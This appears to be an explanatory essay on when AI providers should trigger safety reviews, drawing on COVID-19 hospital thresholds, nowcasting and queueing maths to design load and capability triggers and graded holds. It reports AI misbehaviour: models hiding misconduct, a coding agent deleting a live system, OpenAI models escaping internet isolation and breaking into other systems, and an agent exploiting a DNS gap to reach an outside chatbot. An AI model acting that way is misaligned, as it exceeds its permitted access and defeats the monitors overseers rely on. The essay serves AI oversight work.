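In November 2021 Germany made the seven-day hospitalisation rate its main guide to restrictions, with thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000 people. Officials counted the people whose positive test had been registered in the past week and who had been admitted to hospital. If someone went into hospital ten days after their test was registered, officials added that person to the figure for the week when the test was registered. The latest figure was therefore always incomplete, even when every hospital reported on time. The German authorities defended the method as "a compromise between timeliness and data quality", according to *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*.

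Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, found that the rate published on the day included only 50–60% of the hospitalisations that officials eventually counted. After 14 days it included about 85%, and after 70 days more than 3% were still missing. Officials applied the thresholds to the first published value, so a rate of 3 on the day corresponded to a final rate of 5 to 6.

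Lower thresholds could have corrected for this if the missing share had been constant, but it varied by state. Bremen's same-day figures were more than 75% complete, while Saxony's and Hamburg's were less than 50% complete. A published rate of 3 therefore meant an actual rate below 4 in Bremen and above 6 in Hamburg. The missing reports also made the rate appear to fall in the most recent days when it was rising.

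*Nowcasting* means estimating the present from incomplete data. In the simplest method, an analyst divides the latest figure by the share of reports that has usually arrived by then. If 55% of hospitalisations normally appear in the data on the same day, a published rate of 3 becomes an estimate of about 5.5. Eight teams produced more sophisticated estimates every day from November 2021 to April 2022. Most reduced the error in the uncorrected figures by roughly 80%, and the best by about 90%. The best method also used the number of confirmed cases and allowed for reports up to 84 days late, while most teams allowed for only about 40 days.

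Most teams were overconfident, and the final figure fell outside their stated ranges too often. One of the eight methods also had a bug that went unnoticed until *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* tried to reproduce its results. Fixing the bug cut that method's national error by 12%.

A more serious weakness appeared in Saxony in mid-November 2021, when officials most needed the correction. Overwhelmed hospitals reported more slowly, and the nowcasts came out too low because most of the methods assumed that delays would not change.

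An AI provider can count tokens almost immediately, so its load figures need little correction. Incident counts take longer because staff have to investigate an alert before they can confirm that something went wrong. Suppose they normally confirm 40% of a week's incidents by the end of that week. If they have confirmed 12, the true number is probably about 30. But if staff are overloaded and confirm only 20%, they count six of those 30 incidents, and the usual correction gives 15. The provider would think incidents had halved when it had only fallen behind on investigations. It should therefore publish the average time to investigate an alert alongside the number of incidents.

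### AI indicators from earliest to latest

No published study appears to have measured how much warning any AI indicator gives. The order of the indicators below is based on how providers build and run their services, and the lead times are guesses.

| Indicator | Likely lead | Who holds the data | Typical false signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and power contracts | Months to years | The provider, its suppliers and power companies; some contracts are public | The project is late, or the chips go to training |
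| Data-centre completion | Weeks to months | The owner, the builder and the power company | The new site stands partly empty or replaces an old one |
| Compute shifting to internal use | Days to months | The provider | Customer demand falls, or staff classify jobs differently |
| Tokens and agent-hours served | None beyond the trend | The provider and any cloud company it uses | Longer answers raise the token count without more tasks |
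| Requests refused for lack of capacity | None for current load, but some for the load after an expansion | The provider | Customers reach their own usage limits, or software repeats a failed request |
| Backlog of unreviewed alerts | None for oversight, but perhaps some for harm | The provider | A new detector raises too many alerts, or reviewers clear the queue by rushing |
| Incidents | None | The provider, the people affected and public databases | Better detection looks like more harm |

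Contracts are the earliest indicator, but they are a poor reason to start a review because nobody knows yet which model will run on the chips. They are more useful for planning oversight. In the earlier example, a provider needed 625 readers to check 10 million agent-hours a day. If it signs a contract that will double its serving capacity in a year, it has a year to find another 625 readers or decide to leave some of the new hardware unused.

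Load can also rise sharply without any new chips. Suppose a provider uses 60% of its hardware for training and 40% for serving. When a training run ends, the provider moves half of the training hardware to serving, which raises serving's share to 70% and its capacity by 75%. That increase would normally take nearly five months at fourfold annual growth, and a regulator who watched only construction sites would miss it.

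The main reason to track how a company divides its compute is to see whether AI is taking over more of its research. Chan and colleagues suggest separate categories for stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models and service to customers. Internal use growing faster than customer use may be a sign of this shift, but if both grow together, the company is probably just getting bigger. Companies should already have the data, because they track compute closely to control costs and have to reserve hardware for large training runs months ahead. Because of these reservations, they also know when a large block of chips will become free.

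Outsiders have much less information. Estimates based on public spending figures can't show in detail what the compute is used for, and companies regard the breakdown as highly sensitive because it would help competitors. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. But totals would hide a sudden shift inside one company, so a trigger that applies to individual providers needs figures from each one.

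Tokens are the easiest indicator to use now. Ansari found that all four cloud and AI vendors in the September 2026 survey already count the tokens in each request, and gave this mechanism the highest readiness rating. The vendors also count reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working towards an answer, separately from the tokens in the answer. A provider can therefore see whether its token count rose because customers sent more work or because the model produced more reasoning for the same work. A provider could calculate agent-hours from similar logs, but would need an agreed definition of when an agent is running.

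Energy use per request got the lowest rating, "speculative", because none of the vendors offers this measurement. Data centres and individual chips already have power meters, so Ansari attributes its absence to vendors' product decisions. European rules on data-centre energy reporting may change this. For now, a regulator can compare a provider's token counts only with the power use of a whole site, which also includes training.

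The people who hold usage data are seldom the ones looking for danger. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise* about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They concluded that many of the most informative records, such as internal logs, are proprietary. The groups that monitor AI safety mostly can't see these records, though cloud companies and model vendors can. Outsiders can see even less when someone runs a model on their own hardware.

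Refused requests are informative because served load stops rising when the hardware is full, even if demand keeps rising. A provider could serve a steady 5 million agent-hours a day for months while turning away another 3 million. When new chips arrive, its load could jump to 8 million within days and pass the 7.1 million threshold. Providers also refuse requests when customers reach their usage limits, so they have to record the reason for each refusal.

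A backlog of alerts appears only after there is already a shortage of reviewers, but it may still appear before serious harm. If flagged cases take 800 hours a day to read and reviewers have only 720, the backlog grows by 80 hours a day. After 90 days it contains ten days of work, and a dangerous case that arrives then will wait ten days if reviewers read cases in order.

Incident counts come last and are hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI system may hide its misbehaviour, so the true number of attempts to subvert its developers' work could be much higher than the count. Some incidents also have little to do with load. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent assigned a routine bug fix decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Because a single agent can cause an outage like this, a serious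 incident should start a review at any load.

### A more capable model at the same load

Suppose the provider serving 5 million agent-hours a day replaces its model. The old one could do tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and the new one can do tasks that take a week. If the number of agents stays the same, load won't cross any threshold. It might fall, because the new model may finish the old tasks faster. Yet each agent can now do much more damage, and its work may be harder to check.

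A provider can detect this change by running capability tests before the new model does any real work. Chan and colleagues describe tests of a model's AI research skills as a leading indicator of how far AI could automate AI research, while most of their other metrics measure automation that has already happened. They rate such tests as highly feasible because companies already publish many results.

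The tests also have weaknesses. Real work is messier than a benchmark, test questions can leak into training data, and results vary with the software around the model. A test also stops being useful once models reach its maximum score. Chan and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the maximum on all of the company's cybersecurity tests by February 2026. Reviewers need tests that leave room for improvement, and they should record, next to the reviewed load limit, the range of scores their conclusions cover. A provider should repeat the tests when it gives agents new tools or memory, because these can make an agent more capable without any change to the model.

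### A rule with two indicators

In Arslan and colleagues' model of Austin, 21% of simulated epidemics rebounded when restrictions were relaxed based on hospital admissions alone. When the researchers also required new cases to fall below 5 per 100,000 people in a week, none of the 300 simulations rebounded. With a hypothetical variant 2.5 times as transmissible as the strains before Delta, however, the stricter rule only delayed and reduced the growth.

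Austin had rejected case counts for imposing restrictions, but they were acceptable here because the city seemed to detect a larger share of infections after a surge. An indicator can therefore be reliable enough for one decision but not for another.

For the imaginary AI provider, a simple rule would start a review when either of these happens:

- served load reaches 7.1 million agent-hours a day
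- a model scores above the range that the last review covered.

Requiring both indicators instead would prevent many needless reviews but miss more dangerous changes. Suppose that each indicator has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a quiet quarter and a 20% chance of missing a dangerous change, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in a quiet quarter | Chance of missing a dangerous change |
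|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 10% | 20% |
| Review if either is crossed | 19% | 4% |
| Review only if both are crossed | 1% | 36% |

At the earlier figure of $10 million per review, the "either" rule costs about $1.8 million more per quiet quarter than the "both" rule, but it catches another 32% of dangerous changes. If catching one would prevent $1 billion in damage, the "either" rule is worth the extra cost when the chance of a dangerous change is above about 0.6% a quarter. If it would prevent $100 million, the chance has to be above about 6%.

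The calculation makes the "both" rule look better than it is, because it assumes that either indicator could detect any danger. A rule that required both would miss a more capable model if load didn't rise, and would miss a tenfold increase in copies of the same model, which a capability test can't detect. The indicators' errors may also not be independent. Tokens and agent-hours come from the same logs, so a mistake in the logs could affect both, and pairing them would add little protection.

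The provider can reduce the work caused by false alarms by starting with the short check suggested earlier, in which reviewers spend up to a week deciding whether the conditions of the last review still hold, and running a full review only if they don't. At fourfold annual growth, load rises by less than 3% in a week, so lowering the load threshold from 7.1 million to 6.9 million agent-hours a day would make up for the delay. If both indicators cross their thresholds, the provider should skip the check and begin the full review.

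## Handling swings in demand

So far the imaginary provider's load has grown steadily. Real load jumps when a company launches a product and levels off when the hardware is full. The amount of hardware also changes. Staff will stop taking a trigger seriously if it fires on every jump, but smoothing the figures too much may delay the review until after load has passed its limit.

### A shortage, then a surplus

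Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compared growth in demand for tokens with growth in the world's capacity to produce them. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers had each grown about tenfold in a year, while the capacity to run a model of a given size was growing 3.4-fold a year. If both trends held, occupancy would nearly triple every year, so hardware that was a third full would be full a year later.

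The comparison is rough, as Epoch AI stresses. Token counts mix small models with large ones, prices changed during the year, and better software lets cheaper models take over old work. Capacity also depends heavily on the kind of work. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated that together they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, as a long coding session might. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. A provider could therefore run out of hardware without producing more tokens if its customers moved from short questions to long agent tasks.

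Chip rents had already risen sharply by then. *The Great GPU Shortage*, from SemiAnalysis, reported a 40% rise in rent for Nvidia's H100 chip and described a run on chips as demand for Anthropic's models soared. The investor Tunguz found that the hourly rent of a newer chip, the B200, went from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks. Every major model release since September 2025 had preceded or coincided with a jump in the B200's price. Some of the overlap could be chance, since prices were rising anyway, but launches probably had some effect on demand.

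Providers responded by rationing. Anthropic cut its quotas for peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times, according to Epoch AI. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that developers saw rate limits and blocks on third-party tools as further signs of a shortage. In October, Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) described bitter rivals forming alliances to get computing power.

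Chip rents were falling within weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a SemiAnalysis note that SpaceX, which rents chips to other AI companies, had cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic, according to the note, would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older SpaceX chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* said some AI start-ups had rented more than they needed.

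The reports conflict on whether demand had weakened. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Anthropic would very probably rent much more capacity (IT之家, *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026) and that Google also wanted more (Reuters, *Musk Says Google is Interested in Renting More Computing Capacity From SpaceX*, 2026). His statements are weak evidence because he is selling the capacity. But SemiAnalysis attributes a 10% fall in contract rents for Nvidia's top chips in November to new supply, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Several large blocks of hardware were about to come onto the market, including one of about 300 megawatts that needed new tenants because of US export rules.

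Falling rents therefore don't show that AI activity is falling. They may even come before a rise, because spare chips make it easier to expand. For most of 2026, large companies reserved nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years. By December, a buyer could reserve 20,000 of the top chips for February, and from early 2027 Anthropic's contract with SpaceX allows cancellation at 90 days' notice. Large blocks of chips can then move to new users in about three months, which is how long the imaginary provider needs for a safety review, so a new chip contract may give much less warning than it used to.

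### What served load and occupancy leave out

Rationing makes served load a poor guide to demand. Counting refused requests recovers part of the missing demand, but customers who know their quota soon stop sending requests beyond it, so the count still falls short.

Peak-hour quotas also lead customers to move work to the night, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the figures. Load in the busiest hour then looks the same from week to week while the daily total grows. A provider should therefore record the daily total, the load in the busiest hour and the dates on which it changed its usage limits. If load rises just after the provider relaxes a limit, the increase is probably demand that the limit had been holding back.

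Occupancy can mislead in both directions. Suppose a provider serves 5 million agent-hours a day on hardware that could support 8 million, so its occupancy is 63%. If it hands back a quarter of its chips, occupancy rises to 83%, although its agents are doing the same work as before. If it instead doubles its hardware and serves 9 million agent-hours a day, occupancy falls to 56% while activity rises by 80%.

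### Why 70% full is safe in one unit and risky in another

Even an accurate occupancy figure means different things in units of different sizes. Agner Krarup Erlang, a mathematician at the Copenhagen Telephone Company, published a formula in 1917 for working out how many lines a telephone exchange needed. Hospital planners can use it to estimate how many patients arrive when every bed is taken. If a unit has n beds, the share of arrivals it turns away is

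B = (aⁿ / n!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ/n!)

Here a is the *offered load*, the average number of beds that patients would occupy if the unit never turned anyone away. It equals arrivals per day multiplied by the average stay in days. If one patient arrives each day and stays for a week, the offered load is seven beds, or 70% of capacity in a ten-bed unit.

| Beds | Turned away at an offered load of 70% | Turned away at 85% | Offered load at which the unit turns away 1% |
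|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9% | 14.5% | 45% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 3.4% | 76% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.2% | 84% |

The ten-bed unit turns away about one patient in 13 and the 100-bed unit about one in 7,000, although both have an offered load of 70%. Random variation explains the difference. When patients arrive independently, the number of patients typically varies by about the square root of its average. That is about 2.6 patients for an average of seven and 8.4 for an average of 70, so the smaller unit's three spare beds cover little more than the typical variation, while the larger unit's 30 cover more than three times the typical variation.

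The best-known rule about hospital occupancy, a target of 85%, does not account for a hospital's size. It comes from *Dynamics of bed use in accommodating emergency admissions* (1999), in which Bagust, Place and Posnett simulated emergency admissions to a hypothetical hospital. They found a discernible risk of having no bed for a patient once average occupancy exceeded about 85%, and they expected regular shortages at 90% or more. Health officials and doctors' groups in Britain and Australia then quoted 85% as a target for hospitals in general.

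*Myths of ideal hospital occupancy* (Bain, Taylor and colleagues, 2010) and *The 85% bed occupancy fallacy* (Proudlove, 2020) argue that no single occupancy figure suits every hospital. Erlang's formula supports this view. At an offered load of 85%, a 100-bed unit turns away 1.2% of arrivals, which many managers might accept, but a ten-bed unit turns away about 14%. The 85% figure is still a reasonable warning level for a large general hospital similar to the simulated one.

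The formula assumes that patients arrive independently, which is badly wrong in an epidemic. Infected people infect others, so admissions rise together, and a large hospital fills up along with small ones. A larger pool therefore helps with ordinary variation but very little with a surge.

AI hardware faces almost exclusively the second problem. Five million agent-hours a day equals about 208,000 agents running simultaneously. If customers started them independently, the number would typically vary by only about 460, or 0.2%. Large swings in the provider's load must therefore come from causes that affect many customers at once, such as a launch, a weekend or a change in usage limits.

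### Small teams of reviewers

Erlang's result is more useful when applied to the people who check the agents. The provider in the running example has 625 readers on eight-hour shifts, so about 208 are at work at any time. The provider's ratio rule, described earlier, triggers a review when flagged cases take up 84% of the readers' time. At that level, only about 0.15% of cases would arrive when every reader was busy.

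But suppose that only a team of ten can judge alerts about cyberattacks, and that this work also takes up 84% of its time. If the team had to read each alert at once or not at all, about 14% would arrive when nobody was free. Most alerts can wait, and Erlang's related formula for queues covers that case. If reading times vary randomly around half an hour, about half of the team's alerts would wait, and those would wait 19 minutes on average. In the large pool, fewer than 1% would wait, for about a minute.

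A wait of 19 minutes hardly matters for a routine check, but it would use up most of the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to rule out a serious alarm. The threshold for a small urgent team should therefore be well below 84%. The provider could also train more people to take the team's cases, since only people who can do the same work count toward the pool. The pool on a night shift may be much smaller than the company's total headcount.

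Pooling works less well when alerts share a cause. If a faulty update makes thousands of agents raise the same alarm within an hour, 208 readers may be as overwhelmed as ten. The provider needs a way to pause those agents, because extra readers would not arrive in time.

### Steadying the figures

Austin's alert system used average daily hospital admissions over the past seven days. A seven-day average includes each day of the week once, so a quiet weekend does not lower it. An AI provider with many office customers should average over seven or 28 days for the same reason. A 30-day average would include five Mondays in some periods and four in others.

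The drawback of averaging is that the average lags when load rises steadily. A seven-day average shows roughly what the load was three days ago, and a 28-day average shows what it was about two weeks ago. At fourfold annual growth, the 28-day average is 5% below today's load. The provider can correct for this by lowering its threshold from 7.1 million agent-hours a day to 6.7 million. If load doubled every month, the average would be about 25% too low, and the threshold for a three-month review would fall from 1.25 million to 0.93 million. Austin's growth was even faster at times, and with admissions doubling every ten days, its seven-day average would have been 18% below the current figure.

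Yang and colleagues' model of Austin also required each alert stage to last at least 14 days. This stops a city from closing restaurants on Monday and reopening them on Thursday. It probably also explains why the median time in the strictest stage was exactly 14 days. Admissions often exceeded the threshold only briefly, and the simulated city returned to the milder stage as soon as the two weeks ended.

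In the model, the minimum duration applied to tightening restrictions as well as relaxing them. A city that entered the orange stage yesterday would have to wait 13 more days to enter red. If patient numbers doubled every ten days, they would grow about 2.5-fold in that time. A minimum duration is safer if it applies only to relaxing restrictions. For example, an AI provider could keep a temporary load cap for at least 28 days, but should never have to wait to start a review.

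Hysteresis delays only the end of a measure, and the level set for relaxing it can affect whether an epidemic rebounds. In October 2021, Austin could return to its loosest stage when admissions averaged five a day. *Projections for Variants of Concern under Austin's COVID-19 Staged-Alert System* (Arslan, Morton and colleagues, 2021) reports that 11 of 300 simulated epidemics (3.67%) reached that level. All 11 then rebounded fast enough to threaten intensive-care capacity. When the researchers lowered the level from five to zero, none did. The lower level also prevented these rebounds with hypothetical variants 2 and 2.5 times as transmissible as the strains before Delta.

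A level of zero is extremely cautious, though. A metropolitan area of 2.2 million people would need a week without any COVID-19 admissions to leave Stage 2, which would almost never happen. The result also depends on assumptions about how well vaccines work, how quickly immunity fades and how many people get vaccines and boosters.

Hysteresis can determine when a trigger may fire again, even if the trigger only starts an AI review and imposes no restrictions. Suppose load is slightly above the 7.1 million threshold on weekdays and below it at weekends. A rule based on daily load would trigger a new review every Monday. The provider could instead ignore further crossings after a review until load has fallen below 6.4 million. But load could then rise past 10 million without triggering a second review, so the provider also needs a higher limit that always applies.

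Such a peak limit also catches short surges that an average hides. Suppose load stays at 5 million agent-hours for 23 days and then rises to 14 million for five. The 28-day average is only 6.6 million, just below the threshold. During the surge, though, the readers could cover only 10 million agent-hours and would leave 29% of the flagged cases unread. A peak limit on daily load adds almost no delay, but it brings back some of the false alarms that averaging removed. The provider should set it above ordinary spikes and below the reviewed load limit.

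### One year at the imaginary provider

This hypothetical year shows how the rules differ. The provider starts with a load of 5 million agent-hours a day, a reviewed load limit of 10 million, and hardware that can support 8 million. On day 61 it launches a coding product based on its existing model, so the launch doesn't trigger a review for new capabilities. Customers ask for 11 million agent-hours a day, and the provider tightens its usage limits until new chips arrive on day 241. Because the limits stay in place all summer, nobody knows how much of the summer lull in usage comes from lower demand.

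| Days | Event | Served load (million agent-hours a day) | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | Ordinary business | 5.0 | 63% |
| 61–67 | Product launch; hardware full | 8.0 | 100% |
| 68–150 | Demand settles | 6.0 | 75% |
| 151–240 | Summer lull | 5.0 | 63% |
| 241–248 | New chips double capacity to 16 million; usage limits end | Rises by 0.5 a day, from 5.5 to 9.0 | 34% to 56% |
| 249–365 | Fourfold annual growth resumes | 9.0 to 14.0 if nobody caps it | 56% to 88% |

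Without a cap, load reaches the limit of 10 million on day 276. The next table compares a rule based on raw daily load with two rules that use the 28-day average and the corrected threshold of 6.7 million. One of those two also has a single-day peak limit of 8.5 million.

| Rule | Launch week | Lull | After the new chips arrive | Warning before load reaches 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily load of at least 7.1 million | Review called on day 61 | No review | Day 245 | 31 days |
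| 28-day average of at least 6.7 million | No review | No review | Day 256 | 20 days |
| Same average, or 8.5 million on any day | No review | No review | Day 247 | 29 days |

The raw rule triggers a review for a week-long spike that never comes near the reviewed limit. The average avoids that false alarm but reacts 11 days later than the raw rule when the new chips arrive. Adding the peak limit cuts the delay to two days, so the combined rule works best of the three for this provider. It would work less well if launches often pushed load above 8.5 million.

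Launch week was quiet partly by luck. The hardware was full, so the combined rule didn't fire. If the new chips had already been in place, load could have reached 11 million, more than the last review covered.

An occupancy rule copied from Illinois, requiring at least 20% of capacity to be free, would have done much worse. It would have fired during the launch and then not again until day 341, when load would already have been above the reviewed limit for more than two months.

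None of the rules gives the three months' warning that the review needs, because load nearly doubles in eight days. The provider would have to hold load at 10 million until the review ended, for about 60 days under the raw rule, 62 under the combined rule and 71 under the average alone. It could avoid most of that wait by starting the review around day 150, three months before the new chips go into service. By then it should know which model the chips will run, though it may not have known when it signed the contract. A planned expansion that could take load past the limit should therefore require a review, whatever the current load.

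The lull creates a different risk. At 5 million agent-hours a day, 313 readers can handle the flagged cases, so managers might let the other 312 go. The remaining readers would then have had to leave 44% of the cases unread when load reached 9 million on day 248. None of the three rules in the table would have detected the staff cuts, because load didn't change, but the ratio rule would have triggered a review during the lull.

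## Making sure a crossed threshold leads to a review

These rules work only if somebody acts when an indicator crosses its threshold, and during the pandemic governments often didn't. Some German states ignored a limit their own leaders had agreed to. California followed its rule but kept the figures behind it secret. An AI company would face similar temptations, because it would lose money by doing a review and even more by halting growth.

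### Germany's emergency brake

In early March 2021, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of Germany's 16 states agreed to relax restrictions in steps, with an "emergency brake" in case infections rose again. The brake depended on case rates rather than hospital figures. A region had to return to its earlier, stricter contact limits if its weekly rate stayed above 100 new infections per 100,000 people for three days in a row, according to the German Federal Government's *Emergency brake to be rigorously applied*.

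By 22 March the national rate had risen to 107, from the mid-60s three weeks before, and several states were trying to avoid the tighter rules (Medical Xpress, 2021). Merkel and the state leaders met that day and promised to apply the brake rigorously. Six days later Merkel complained in a television interview that "some states are doing it, others are not yet doing it". Each state could ultimately set its own rules (Medical Xpress, *Merkel urges errant German states to stick to virus plan*, 2021), and Saarland planned to reopen leisure and sports venues after Easter to anyone with a negative test.

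A federal law then took the decision away from the states. Parliament's lower house passed it on 21 April and its measures began on 24 April, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *FAQ on the new Protection against Infections Act*. The measures began 33 days after the national rate stood at 107. Every region above 100 faced the same shutdowns and overnight curfews, despite huge protests in Berlin, Medical Xpress (2021) reported. Under the law, the measures tied to a threshold ended two days after a district had spent five consecutive working days below it, according to guidance from the State of North Rhine-Westphalia.

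*Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* (Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues, 2021) estimates that before the law, the states' uneven measures had slowed the weekly rise in cases by about half, and by about three-quarters where contact limits were stronger. After the law took effect, cases fell in every state and age group. The study can't show how much of this fall the law caused, because it had no comparison group, vaccination was under way and growth had already begun to slow around Easter. Hamburg had imposed a curfew and strict contact limits three weeks before the law, and its trend did not change significantly when the law took effect. The restrictions themselves probably slowed the spread, and the law mattered because it made the other states adopt them.

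The threshold was 100 in both March and April. But in March, a state leader who applied the brake took the blame for closing local businesses, while neighbouring states shared the benefit of fewer infections. Merkel's party was also losing support six months before a general election.

Poor preparation was a separate problem. The leaders had agreed on a five-day shutdown over Easter but dropped it two days later because they had left too little time to organise it. An AI provider that has never practised capping its load might also find that it has too little time to organise a cap when it needs one.

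### California's secret projections

California's regional stay-at-home order applied where less than 15% of intensive-care capacity was free. The state decided when a region could leave the order by projecting the region's free capacity four weeks ahead. It lifted the order in the last three regions on 25 January 2021 because their projected free capacity exceeded 15%, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Public Health Officials Lift Regional Stay at Home Order for All Regions* (2021). The public radio station NSPR reported that the most recent figures, from two days earlier, showed 1.3% of capacity free in the San Joaquin Valley and none in Southern California.

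The state had not published the projections or the formula. A spokeswoman, Kate Folmar, said that changing conditions in hospitals "cannot be boiled down to a single data point" and that trying to do so would mislead people. Coronavirus experts, a public-access organisation and a business group wanted the figures released. The state published the projections on the day it lifted the order, but it did not explain how the case and transmission rates it also released might affect future bed numbers, according to the New Ulm Journal's *California reveals data used to lift stay-at-home order* (2021).

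The forecast for late February could have been right even though ICUs were full in January. The state had sent 4,100 medical workers to understaffed facilities and opened 16 alternative care sites, according to CapRadio's *California lifts regional stay at home order for all counties* (2021). But neither a restaurant owner who thought the stay-at-home order had lasted too long nor a nurse who thought it had ended too soon could check the forecast.

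Forecasts are also riskier for lifting a measure than for imposing one. An AI provider that wrongly forecasts rising load runs an unnecessary review, but one that wrongly forecasts falling load removes a cap while its reviewers are still overwhelmed. A provider could start a review on a forecast, but should lift a cap only when current figures support it, as the German law did. It should also publish the forecasting formula before anyone knows whose interests the result will serve.

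### Why people don't act

Germany's March agreement failed because it imposed no legal duty and because the people deciding bore the consequences. In 2020 Ontario set the thresholds for its restrictions above the levels that experts had advised, so a region could obey the rule while exceeding the experts' limit. Austin could still declare its strictest stage in August 2021, but Texas had barred local mandates, so the city could only make recommendations.

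All of this could happen inside an AI company. A head of safety who calls for a review will delay sales that colleagues have already promised to investors, and the people the review protects may be strangers who never learn that an agent nearly harmed them. If the rule requires a review after a "significant" increase in load, managers can argue that a 40% rise isn't significant. Even if the rule names a figure, they can argue that repeated requests inflated the count. Someone could also falsify the count, which is a matter for auditors.

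Precise definitions settle some of these arguments in advance. For the rest, the rule can require the review to go ahead while the argument continues. A dispute over whether load is 7.0 or 7.2 million agent-hours a day can easily last longer than a week, and by then the load will have passed both figures.

### A graded response

Austin's planners found that a city without moderate stages spent far longer in its strictest stage. An AI provider could likewise begin with less burdensome steps. The following proposal is for the imaginary provider with a reviewed load limit of 10 million agent-hours a day.

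| Step | What starts it | Who decides | Deadline | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Any indicator crosses its threshold | Nobody; software notifies the head of safety, the board and an outside assessor | Same day | A written result from the targeted tests |
| Targeted tests | The notice | The head of safety | 7 days | A finding that the last review still applies and that load should stay below the limit for at least three months |
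| Full review | Failed or unfinished tests, or two indicators crossed at once | Reviewers who report to the board | Three months | A new limit and its conditions, signed by the reviewers |
| Hold on growth | Load reaches the limit, or the review misses its deadline | Nobody; the hold starts by default | Same day | A signed review |

The targeted tests have to be small enough to finish in a week. Staff could recount the load from the raw logs, measure the backlog of unread alerts and plant some sabotage to see whether reviewers catch it. If the provider has changed the model or given it new tools, staff would also repeat the capability tests. A week is too short to discover an unfamiliar danger, so the tests can only show whether the old conclusions still apply.

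After a serious incident, the provider should skip the first two steps, immediately pause the agents involved, and begin a full review regardless of load.

The timetable follows from the earlier formula. Suppose load grows fourfold a year and the trigger is 6.9 million agent-hours a day, which leaves a week for the tests. Load passes 7.1 million on day 7, when the full review begins, and reaches 10 million around day 98, when the review is due. If the reviewers needed another month and load were not held at 10 million, it would climb to about 11.3 million. If it were held, the provider would be turning away about 11% of the work customers wanted by the end of that month.

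That loss gives managers a reason to supply the reviewers with staff and data on time, but also to press them to sign an unfinished review. The reviewers' pay and promotion therefore shouldn't depend on anyone who loses sales during a hold. The reviewers should also be free to approve a small interim increase, perhaps to 10.5 million, when they have checked most of the evidence and found nothing alarming. Otherwise they must choose between signing too early and continuing a hold that seems out of proportion to what remains unchecked.

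Providers already know how to slow growth in load. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its Astra model was straining its hardware (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Existing subscribers kept their service. A safety hold could work the same way, except that the reason would be a shortage of reviewed capacity instead of chips.

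### OpenAI's August pause

The nearest thing to a tested AI trigger is OpenAI's response to two events. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, several of its models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy.

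That policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model while it is still in development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause until further safeguards are ready. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. According to Fortune, the company had never before paused any development for safety reasons.

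This is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on its own threshold at considerable expense, since OpenAI says the tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research. However, a break-in at another company had just attracted wide attention, and the announcement cites that incident alongside Astra, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have acted on the threshold alone. OpenAI also chose how long the pause lasted and which work it covered, and smaller training runs continued.

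Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that, on the day OpenAI announced the pause, it also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. The company presented the rewrite as an extension of the existing safeguards, and the rewrite did tighten several of them. Still, it is uncomfortable for a company to revise its rule in the month the rule first applies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, and the company had launched Astra by 11 September.

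The framework also leaves the decision with people who stand to lose from a delay. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The German state leaders were in a similar position in March 2021, although they had no board above them.

### An alarm on 20 September

A month after the August announcement, a real case tested OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

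An agent in a restricted training environment was working on a research question that involved searching for information when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. It used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff ended the run by hand only after two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the alert was of the most serious kind, this was five times as long as the rule allowed.

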